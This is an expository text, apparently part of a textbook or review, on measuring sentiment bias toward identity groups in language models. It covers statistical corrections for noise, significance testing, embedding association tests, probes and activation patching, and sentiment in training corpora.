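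For the variance between groups, the error has a simple form. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the average of $\sigma_k^2$, on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower therefore subtract it:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (\bar{s}_k - \bar{s})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

If the observed variance is 0.0040 and every standard error is 0.05, the corrected variance is 0.0015. The typical difference from the mean falls from 0.063 to 0.039.

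Confidence intervals need a second correction. Researchers often compute them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and recalculating the result each time. But resampling adds roughly as much random error as the data already contained. In a simulation of 100 groups with the same true accuracy, the usual 95 percent intervals never contained the correct variance of zero, even after the first correction. After subtracting about twice the average squared standard error from each resampled variance, 99.7 percent of the intervals contained zero.

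### Huang and colleagues' measures

Huang and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein distance to the study of sentiment bias. In their example of the baker and the accountant, the distance between the two sets of 1,000 scores was 0.13, and the baker's scores were more positive.

Their full test used 10 country names, 29 occupations, and 17 male and 17 female first names, with ten templates for each of the three categories. At 1,000 continuations per prompt, the occupations alone required 290,000 texts from each model. The researchers summarized them with two measures. With $M$ templates and $K$ groups, the individual fairness score is the average distance over all pairs of groups within each template:

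$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a<b} W_1\!\left(P_a^m, P_b^m\right)$$

Here $P_a^m$ is the distribution of scores for group $a$ in template $m$. The group fairness score first combines each group's texts from all templates into one distribution, $P_a$, and compares it with the distribution for all texts, $P_*$:

$$\mathrm{GF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} W_1\!\left(P_a, P_*\right)$$

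Lower is better for both scores. Gaps that point in opposite directions can cancel out in the group score. If bakers score 0.7 and accountants 0.3 in one template, and the reverse in another, the group score is 0 but the individual score is 0.4. The two scores are also on different scales, because the group score compares each group with the combined texts, while the individual score compares the groups with each other. With two groups of equal size, the first distance is half the second.

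The researchers trained one model with 708 million parameters on news articles and another with 257 million on Wikipedia, and compared both with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. GPT-2 scored worst in most cases, and the researchers suggest this may be due to its training on web pages. But the models also differed in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The researchers also chose the ten countries that drew the most positive or negative text from their own model, so the distances between Syria and Denmark, for example, are not typical of countries in general.

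#### What the mitigation cost

Huang and colleagues then trained their two models further to reduce the bias. One method penalized a model when swapping the identity term changed its internal representation of a sentence. The other applied the penalty only to the part of the representation that predicted sentiment. Both improved the fairness scores, and stronger penalties generally improved them more. The table shows the trade-off for the model trained on news when the identity terms were occupations.

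| Version | Perplexity | Continuations related to the prompt | Continuations that mention the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment penalty, weakest | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment penalty, strongest | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Whole-representation penalty, strongest | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, hardly changed, but the models increasingly ignored the occupation. With an even stronger penalty on the whole representation, the model wrote almost the same text about a sheriff and a designer, and the text had little to do with either job. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model has stopped using the identity term, so anyone evaluating a mitigation should check whether the answers still fit the prompts.

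### Differences between two samples from the same model

Two sets of continuations of the same prompt will have different scores because the model samples its words. These random differences tend to cancel over many prompts in a difference in means, but they can't cancel in a Wasserstein distance, which counts every difference as positive. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected Wasserstein distance between two samples from the same distribution is as follows.

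| Texts per group | Expected distance with no bias |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

The distance of 0.2 in the example with four texts is therefore not evidence of bias. The baker and accountant result is about nine times what chance would produce. In a smaller check, Huang and colleagues had people rate 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant, and the distance fell from 0.333 before mitigation to 0.056 after it. A distance of 0.056 is about as low as can be expected with 50 texts per occupation, so it is consistent with no remaining bias but doesn't rule out a small amount.

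Repeated runs show how large the random differences are for a particular model. The researcher gives the model each prompt twice, measures the distance between the two sets of answers, and compares it with the distance between groups. Repeated runs are needed even at a temperature of 0. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs that were supposed to be deterministic. The same audit uses one random seed for both versions of a case, so that they start from the same random numbers. This should reduce the noise in a comparison, though few closed models support it reliably.

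### Fresh news and the noise in its results

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman et al., 2026) bases its test on new BBC and Reuters stories. Using new stories avoids memorized text, and developers can't easily have tuned their models to them, as they may have with older test sets. Each prompt combines a headline and short description with one of 42 identities and one of seven questions, such as "I am Y. How should I feel after reading article X?", so each story produces 294 prompts. The main study used four batches of news and 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with VADER as the scorer.

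The researchers calculated how much the answers differed in content and in sentiment across the identities in each category, such as religion. For content, they also defined a correction for noise. If $D$ is the average difference between answers for different identities, and $N$ is the average difference between repeated answers for the same identity, the corrected score is

$$\max(0,\; D - N)$$

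They did not define a similar correction for sentiment, and their main tables report uncorrected scores for both. The controls in their appendix show how much correcting the scores matters.

| Prompts | Difference in content | Difference in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| With identities | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| With identities, reworded | 0.048 | 0.511 |
| With meaningless labels such as "Group A" | 0.023 | 0.501 |
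| With no identity | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.014 | 0.492 |

Repeating the same prompt produced 96 percent of the sentiment difference. Only 0.021 of the 0.513 could be due to the identities, and 0.009 of that also appeared with meaningless labels. One likely reason for the large variation between repeats is that VADER pushes the scores of long texts towards −1 or 1, so a few different words can move an answer from one end of the scale to the other. For content, repetition explains only 28 percent of the difference, so the models changed what they wrote for different readers much more clearly than they changed their tone.

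This affects the comparison between companies. The average sentiment difference was 0.541 for Google's models, 0.517 for OpenAI's and 0.489 for Anthropic's. The gap between the highest and lowest is 0.052, more than twice the effect of identity. It could simply mean that the tone of Google's models varies more from one run to the next. Separate figures for repeated prompts at each company would show whether this is the case, but the paper gives only the overall average.

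The number of identities in each category may also have affected the results, because noise alone could produce larger sentiment differences in categories with more identities. Political orientation, with five identities, had the smallest difference (0.502). The largest were in gender and sexuality (0.522), which had eight identities, and socioeconomic status (0.519), which had nine.

Fresh news also makes it harder to track a model over time, because the stories change. Google's average fell from 0.586 in the first batch to 0.546 in the second, again a larger change than the effect of identity. Running some old stories alongside the new ones would help separate a change in the model from a change in the news.

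Subtracting $N$ works well for the content score because of how that score is calculated, much as it does for the variance between groups. It is only a rough correction for a range or a Wasserstein distance. When the true gap is large, random error adds little to either of them, so subtracting all of $N$ removes too much. The $\max$ also causes a small error. It changes negative results to zero but keeps positive ones, so the average of many corrected scores will be slightly above zero even for an unbiased model.

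### Allowing for changes in wording

Swapping an identity term changes the wording of a prompt as well as the group, and models can react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when the researchers changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

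Yang and colleagues re-examined a study of medical advice that had found effects of gender and writing style in two Llama models. They compared the effect of each gender or style change with that of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words, since larger rewordings change more answers. Of 24 combinations of change, task and model, 14 had effects larger than repeated sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Comparing the effects only with repeated sampling would therefore have led to a false conclusion in those 12 cases.

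These tests measured how much the answers changed, in any direction. Measuring the direction of change gives a clearer result, because paraphrases shift answers both ways and their effects largely cancel out. When the researchers changed the gender in professional biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. This drop was far larger than chance would explain, even though the model changed its final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

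Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict, and the medical advice study had only 100 cases, so an effect that fails the test may still exist. For a sentiment test, the best protection is probably to use the signed gap and many templates. If the word "gay" lowers sentiment in nearly all of them, the quirks of one sentence can't be the reason.

### Significance tests

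A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Counterfactual pairs need a paired test, such as the t-test that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used.

Most standard tests also assume that the observations are independent. Sentences from one template are not, because a frame that draws negative words for gay neighbors will probably do so for gay cousins as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for how much information this costs, known as the design effect:

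$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations from the same template. Suppose a test has ten templates with 1,000 pairs each, and the correlation between the gaps is only 0.05. The design effect is about 51, so the 10,000 pairs contain as much information as 196 independent ones. Generating more continuations from the same ten templates could never raise that number above 200.

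*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation. These become unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds similar problems with standard confidence intervals in small evaluations and favors Bayesian models that include the clusters.

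For a test with ten or twenty templates, a simpler option is to calculate the average gap for each template and randomly reverse the signs. If the identity term makes no difference, a gap of 0.03 is as likely as one of −0.03. Ten templates allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of them in which the average across templates is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Ten gaps that all have the same sign give a p-value of about 0.002.

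Shuffling also works for ranges and distances. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026) tests whether models write different code when the prompt assigns them a gender or nationality. The researchers shuffled the results among identities within each programming task 1,000 times and compared the real spread with the spreads after shuffling. The equivalent in a sentiment test is to shuffle scores among groups within each template. Chance inflates the real and shuffled values equally, so they need no separate correction. But this method shows only whether identity mattered in the chosen templates, whereas reversing the signs of the template averages also indicates whether it would matter in similar ones.

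#### Testing many groups at once

Comparing every pair of 42 identities takes 861 tests, and an unbiased model would still fail about 43 of them at the 5 percent level. Three corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method uses that same threshold for the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each one after that. Both limit the chance of getting any false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

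For example, suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200. Only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, the first three are under Holm, and the first four are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, the most lenient, suits a search for possible problems that later tests will check. A public claim that a model is biased against a particular group calls for one of the stricter methods.

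The correction has to include every test the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to all comparisons between models, not only those a user might be tempted to report. For studies of more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents a single statistical model that covers both paired tests and clusters of related questions.

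A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is fair, since the test may have been too small to detect a gap. With the usual 5 percent threshold, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.012, the test will often miss gaps below 0.034. To claim that two groups get equal treatment, a researcher should decide in advance what gap is small enough to ignore, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero.

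### Separating a label from the facts that go with it

Templates change only the identity term, but real people in different groups also differ in other ways. If a model writes more negatively to one group of loan applicants, the cause could be their group or their finances. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a study design that separates these two causes.

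They took datasets of loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants, and sampled from each 100 people for whom a prediction model had recommended an unfavorable decision. Five language models then wrote each person an explanation of the decision. The prompt either stated a protected attribute, such as sex or age, left it out, or gave a false value while keeping the rest of the profile unchanged. Sentiment was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by their sum.

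These three versions allow five comparisons. The clearest result came from GPT-4.1's explanations of why students had to take remedial classes.

| Comparison | What could cause a difference | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys, sex stated | Label or profile | 0.44 and 0.37 |
| Girls and boys, sex left out | Profile | No significant difference |
| Same students, sex stated and left out | Stating the label | No significant difference |
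| Same girls, labelled as girls and as boys | Value of the label | 0.44 and 0.36 |
| Girls labelled as boys, and actual boys | Profile | No significant difference |

The word for the student's sex, not grades or absences, appears to have caused the gap. The explanations didn't mention sex, so a boy reading his own couldn't notice the effect.

In loan decisions, by contrast, Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's financial profiles even when the prompt labelled them as men's (0.03, against 0.12 for actual men). More of the women had a negative checking-account balance, which the model tended to describe harshly, but Van den Bulck and colleagues could not explain most of the gap. Removing the applicant's sex from the prompt would not fix such a gap.

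Only six sentiment differences in the study were significant after correction, and only one of them was a simple difference between two groups with the attribute stated. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to small batches of tests. That type of comparison alone had about 50 batches, so two or three could contain a false result by chance. The result for boys is more convincing than this suggests, because relabelling girls as boys gave a corrected p-value of 0.002 and brought their scores almost exactly to the level of actual boys. However, the researchers used one prompt template and generated each explanation once. Repeating the test with several wordings would show whether the effect is general.

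### Whether sentiment should be equal

Using any of these measures assumes that a gap should be reduced. Whether that is right depends on what fairness requires, and Gallegos and colleagues conclude that no single definition suits every case. One definition in their survey, invariance, requires a model's output to stay the same when the group changes, so it allows no gap. Another, replicated distributions, requires the words a model uses about a group to be as frequent as they are in some reference text, so it allows any gap that the reference contains. The result then depends on who chooses the reference and whether it is fair itself.

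The country templates that Huang and colleagues used show why invariance can be too strict. One begins "I saw news about Syria today, and". In 2019, Syria was in a civil war, so a continuation about it would reasonably be sadder than one about Denmark, and a model that wrote equally cheerful text about both would be misleading. Another template begins "People from Syria are". A war doesn't make the people who lived through it less kind or less capable, so a negative description of their character is prejudiced. The individual fairness score averages the two templates and counts the sentiment gaps in both as bias.

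Expressing sadness can also be inappropriate, even when it is meant kindly. BlenderBot replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to an autistic dad, treating autism as bad news although he hadn't said anything sad. The same reply would have been appropriate if he had said that his son was ill.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research focuses too much on treating groups identically, and that models should recognize differences between groups when these are relevant. It also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination and can make differences seem natural or fixed. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that models forced to treat groups identically can make serious factual errors. It proposes that models may be replacing a hard question about the situation with an easier one about equal treatment, whereas earlier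 studies had concluded that models cannot recognize relevant differences.

The main argument for equal sentiment is that it is simple to check and hard to manipulate. If developers may defend a gap as accurate, they can defend almost any gap, since negative stereotypes often come with statistics that appear to support them. A group average is also weak evidence about the individual in a prompt. Even if unemployment is higher in one group, that is no reason to describe a particular neighbor from that group as lazy.

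These positions conflict less in practice than in principle, because the right standard depends mostly on the prompt. When nothing in the prompt makes identity relevant, as in "The neighbor is very good at", it is reasonable to require equal sentiment. When the prompt is about events or policies that affect groups differently, accuracy is a better standard, and sentiment scores don't measure it. Haque and colleagues divided their stories in a similar way and found that sentiment differed slightly more between identities for topics such as immigration and healthcare (0.519) than for topics such as sports and weather (0.507).

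Van den Bulck and colleagues judge differences by their cause instead of their topic. They consider a difference potentially legitimate if it comes from a person's own circumstances, but generally not if it comes only from the label. This works well for explanations of individual decisions, where the prompt contains the relevant facts, but less well for short templates, where the label is often the only fact in the prompt and a label such as "Syria" does carry information about the news.

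Before running the test, researchers should therefore sort their templates into those where identity should make no difference and those where it might. The first set can support a claim about bias. For the second, people with relevant knowledge have to read the texts and judge whether each difference in tone is justified.

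## Examining the internals and training data of open models

A sentiment gap in a model's answers shows that identity terms affect the tone of its text, but not how. With access to the weights, a researcher can read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and change them to see whether the gap shrinks. If the developer has also published the training text, the researcher can check how it portrays each group.

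### Word embedding association tests

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Words with similar uses tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used cosine similarity to build the word embedding association test, or WEAT. They based it on a psychological test in which people paired European American names with pleasant words more readily than African American names. If $A$ is a list of pleasant words and $B$ a list of unpleasant ones, the association of a name $w$ is

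$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

For two lists of names, $X$ and $Y$, the effect size is the difference between their average associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the names:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\mathrm{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\; s(w)}$$

The table gives made-up similarities for two names from each group.

| Name | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | $s(w)$ |
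|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, first name | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Group X, second name | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Group Y, first name | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Group Y, second name | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

The groups average 0.14 and −0.02, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.103, so $d$ is 0.16/0.103, or about 1.55. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the names between the groups and counts how often $d$ is at least as large as it was for the original grouping. There are only six ways to split four names into two pairs, so the p-value in this example can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, and a real test needs longer lists.

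The effect size of 1.55 measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. If all four associations were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.55, so it can't be compared with a sentiment gap in generated text.

The result also depends on the word lists. The standard pleasant and unpleasant lists have 25 words each. "Love" and "vomit" are uncontroversial, but the pleasant list also contains "diploma" and "diamond", and the unpleasant list contains "poverty", "jail" and "prison". A group that often appears in articles about poverty may get a low score even if those articles are sympathetic.

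### Versions for sentences and contextual models

WEAT requires one fixed vector per word, as in older systems such as word2vec. BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so researchers have to decide which sentences to take the vectors from.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into a bland template such as "This is TERM" and compares the resulting sentence vectors. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which introduced SEAT, reports many significant effects but also odd results that may not hold beyond the specific words and sentences tested. The paper offers two explanations: the templates may carry more meaning than they seem to, and cosine similarity may be a poor measure for sentence vectors.

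*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also found erratic results when its templates contained more context. As further evidence against SEAT, the paper reports that the test found no significant bias in a debiased BERT on four of six test sets. This evidence is weaker, because successful debiasing would produce the same result.

Guo and Caliskan (2021) treated the choice of sentence as a source of random variation. Their method, CEAT, runs 10,000 association tests on vectors from different contexts and combines the effect sizes in a meta-analysis. Like using many templates in a test of generated text, this limits the effect of any one unusual sentence on the result.

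Before using any of these tests, it makes sense to check that a model's vectors capture pleasantness. *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) did this by comparing each word's association score with human ratings of its pleasantness. In GPT-2's top layer, the correlation was only 0.32. A few neurons with very large values dominated all the vectors, and earlier research had found that almost any two words in that layer have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Removing the dominant directions raised the correlation to 0.76. Eight of ten WEAT bias tests then showed stronger stereotypes, so the raw vectors would have made GPT-2 look less biased.

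They also found that a word's vector reflects the tone of its sentence. In the layer below the top, the correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for sentences like "This is vomit" but 0.55 when the context clashed with the word, as in "It is very pleasant to think of vomit". The correlation never exceeded 0.46 for words that GPT-2 splits into pieces, while it started at 0.70 for words kept whole. Association scores for a rare identity term like "alloromantic" are therefore probably less reliable than those for "gay".

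### Fitting a sentiment probe

A probe replaces cosine similarity with a direction that the researcher fits to the model. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, gave the 50 WEAT words to five models, one word at a time, and recorded the activations in each layer. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones. The classifier's weights form a direction $u$, and the score of any other vector $v$ is its position along that direction:

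$$S(v) = \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}$$

To check the probe, they compared its scores for 399 words with human ratings. The table shows the correlations in each model's top layer.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The probe was better in every model, but still poor in RoBERTa, where it reached 0.66 in a lower layer. A noisy probe tends to find smaller gaps, so a small effect in RoBERTa's top layer could mean low bias or bad measurement. Choosing the layer that best matches human ratings, before looking at any groups, would reduce this problem. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) does a similar check with 44,728 rated words and reports a correlation of 0.71 in the best layer.

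Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues then applied the probe to phrases that mention groups. In each phrase, the word "person" followed one word from each of 12 pairs, such as "young"/"old" and "heterosexual"/"homosexual", which gave $2^{12}$, or 4,096, phrases. They scored only "person", which has no strong tone of its own, so any difference in score had to come from the words before it.

Averaged over the five models, the largest effect sizes were 0.60 for "cisgender" over "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" over "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" over "homosexual". For two groups of equal size, an effect size of $d$ accounts for $d^2/4$ of the variation in scores, so 0.60 accounts for 9 percent. Some effects in individual models were much larger. In GPT-Neo, "homosexual" appeared in more than 99 percent of the phrases that ranked in the least pleasant tenth.

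Some of these gaps may not be bias. "Poverty" was one of the unpleasant words used to fit the probe, and being destitute is unpleasant, so part of the class effect comes from what the words mean. Word frequency may also contribute, since "cisgender" is about 20 times rarer than "transgender" in books.

The phrases always listed the traits in the same order, and the three largest effects came from traits in the second half of the list, closer to the word "person". The researchers note that testing every order would take about 2 trillion sentences, but a few hundred random orders would have been enough to show whether position matters.

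### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can detect information about sentiment in a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. For example, a probe could rate the vector for "person" as slightly less pleasant after "transgender", while later layers don't use the difference and the model writes about transgender people as it does about anyone else. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

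Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used film reviews to find a sentiment direction in models' activations. They filled templates such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either positive or negative words. The simplest of their five methods subtracted the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In GPT-2, the five methods gave directions with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

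They then ran pairs of matching positive and negative reviews through the model and copied only the sentiment part of the activations from one to the other, which is called directional patching. If $h$ is an activation from the negative review, $\tilde{h}$ the matching activation from the positive one, and $u$ the sentiment direction with length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \big((\tilde{h} - h) \cdot u\big)\, u$$

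Everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same. If the model now continues the negative review with "great" instead of "terrible", it must be using something along $u$. The table shows how often patching a single layer of Pythia-1.4b, a base model, reversed its answer.

| How the researchers found the direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training it to change the model's answer | 100% | 53.5% |
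| Logistic regression, a standard probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so damage from editing the model doesn't fully explain the other results. But the standard probe reversed only about one in six answers on real reviews, even though it worked well on the templates. A probe's accuracy also doesn't predict its influence very well. In GPT-2, the logistic regression probe was slightly better at classifying words than the direction trained to change answers (89 versus 86 percent).

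Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction altogether, which eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36 percent. The model seems to collect the sentiment of a clause at neutral places such as commas and names. A researcher who changes the activations only at the word "gay" could therefore miss much of the word's effect, because the model may already have copied the sentiment to later words.

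To adapt the same method to identity groups, a researcher runs "The gay neighbor is" and "The straight neighbor is" through the model, copies the part of the second prompt's activations that lies along the sentiment direction into the first, and lets the model continue the text. If the sentiment gap falls from 0.06 to 0.02, the direction accounts for about two thirds of it. Patching a random direction should leave the gap near 0.06. The researcher also needs to check that the text still makes sense, because an edit that makes it incoherent can also shrink the gap.

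#### Removing identity instead of sentiment

Researchers can also remove the information about the group. They fit a direction $g$ that separates sentences about one group from those about another, scale it to length 1, and subtract that part of each activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\, g$$

If the sentiment gap disappears, it depended on information along $g$, but if it remains, the model may still have that information elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that removing a gender direction from word vectors left the words in much the same clusters as before. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly fit a new direction and remove it.

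Removing too much identity information leaves a model unable to tell gay neighbors from straight ones. It will have no sentiment gap, but it also can't write sensibly about a gay couple's wedding. Huang and colleagues found the same failure with their strongest penalties, when the models began to ignore the occupation in the prompt.

### Whether internal measures predict bias in outputs

Many researchers have used association tests to show that a debiasing method works, assuming that a lower score means fairer behavior. For example, *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) includes SEAT, one such test, in its evaluation.

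In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with word2vec and fastText, two systems that give each word a fixed vector. They made many versions of the vectors, some less biased than the originals and some more biased. They built an application with each version, either a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to or a hate speech detector. They then checked whether the WEAT effect size predicted the application's accuracy gap between groups.

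WEAT scores correlated positively with the systems' bias in only a few conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. When the researchers measured bias only by how much of the hate speech the detectors caught, the correlation was positive if they had edited finished vectors and negative if they had changed the training text. In Spanish, WEAT scores for gender bias did not correlate positively with the detectors' gaps, and scores for bias against migrants did so in only one narrow setting. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

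One objection is that the two measures may have captured different biases. A detector can miss abuse of women for many reasons unrelated to how close "woman" is to "family". The clearest correlation came from the pronoun task, which used occupations that closely matched the career words in WEAT. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) addresses this mismatch by taking the words for the internal measure from the dataset that tests the application.

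For sentiment, the probe and the scorer match more closely, since both measure pleasantness. The study also covered only fixed word vectors and classifiers, so it doesn't rule out that a probe could predict the tone of generated text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect the relationship to be less clear in more complex models, but they didn't test any.

Anyone with an open-weight model can check whether an internal score tracks output sentiment by measuring both for each identity term and correlating them. This requires many terms, because with 30, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, which is too wide to be useful. Until such a check succeeds for a particular model, internal measures are better for investigating a sentiment gap already found in the output than for showing that no gap exists.

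### Counting sentiment in the training text

Researchers can also examine how the training text describes each group. The basic method is to find every paragraph that contains an identity term, look up the paragraph's words in a sentiment list, and calculate what share of the sentiment-bearing words are positive.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the training data in C4, a public collection of web pages. The paper compared "Jewish" and "Arab" because a model had associated "Jewish" with positive sentiment 67.1 percent of the time and "Arab" 37.0 percent of the time. The table shows the share of positive words in the C4 text.

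| Text | Paragraphs with "Jewish" | Paragraphs with "Arab" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 points |
| New York Times pages | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 points |
| Al Jazeera pages | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 points |

The gap in C4 is in the same direction as the gap in the model, but with only two groups, this would happen by chance half the time. The Al Jazeera comparison has a margin of error of about three points because the outlet's paragraphs with "Jewish" contain only 1,600 sentiment words. Al Jazeera's much lower percentages for both groups probably reflect the subjects it covers more than its attitude to either group.

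Counting words in this way is crude. Only about 1 percent of the words in these paragraphs were on the sentiment list, and those words were counted whether or not they described the group. A paragraph mourning the victims of the Holocaust is full of negative words but isn't hostile to Jewish people. The paper also left out the word "Black" because it usually doesn't refer to ethnicity, so some of the groups that matter most in bias research are the hardest to count.

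A stronger study would use a fully open model such as OLMo and compare sentiment in its training text with sentiment in its output for dozens of identity terms, controlling for how common each term is. A correlation still wouldn't prove that the training text caused the differences in output. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a method to trace bias in word vectors back to its sources in the training text.

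### "We are" and "They are" in four corpora

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) compared the sentiment of sentences that begin with "We are" and "They are" to test whether language models write more positively about "us" than "them", whatever the group. For a human baseline, they took 2,000 sentences of each kind from each of four corpora that developers commonly use for pretraining. A RoBERTa classifier labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

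The study then estimated two odds ratios for each corpus, controlling for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The first compares the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive with the same odds for a "They are" sentence. The second compares the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative with the same odds for a "We are" sentence. The figures for each corpus come from an earlier version of the study.

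| Corpus | "We are" more positive | "They are" more negative |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.65 | 2.21 |
| OpenWebText | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| OLM (web pages from late 2022) | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| The Pile | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| All four | 1.68 | 1.69 |

The paper describes an odds ratio of 1.68 as "68% more likely", but it is the odds that are 68 percent higher. If 30 percent of "They are" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.68 means that 42 percent of "We are" sentences are positive, which makes them 40 percent more likely to be positive.

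Hu and colleagues found that most base models had ratios similar to the human average. The four corpora include a copy of GPT-2's training data (OpenWebText) and the training data of the Pythia models (The Pile), which allows a closer comparison for these models. In all four sizes of GPT-2 and all eight of Pythia, the ratio for negative "They are" sentences was higher than in the matching corpus. For Pythia, it ranged from 1.79 to 2.85, compared with 1.43 in The Pile.

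These models may exaggerate the hostility in their training data, but the sampling also differed. The models started from just two words, while sentences in the corpora follow other text, and the generation settings excluded the least likely tokens.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns social groups. On the web, "We are" often introduces a company praising itself, and "They are" can refer to objects such as shoes. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for the topic of the models' sentences, and most of the gaps remained. They also tried prompts such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are" on the smallest GPT-2 and got similar ratios. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) extends the test to Chinese and again finds differences between "we" and "they". In several models, the feminine form of "they" led to more toxic text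 than the default form.

### Removing sentences from the training data

To test whether training data can cause such gaps, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for positive "We are" sentences and from 1.83 to 6.50 for negative "They are" sentences. The fine-tuning caused these increases, but the study did not compare partisan tweets with nonpartisan ones, so part of the effect could come from how people write on Twitter rather than from partisanship.

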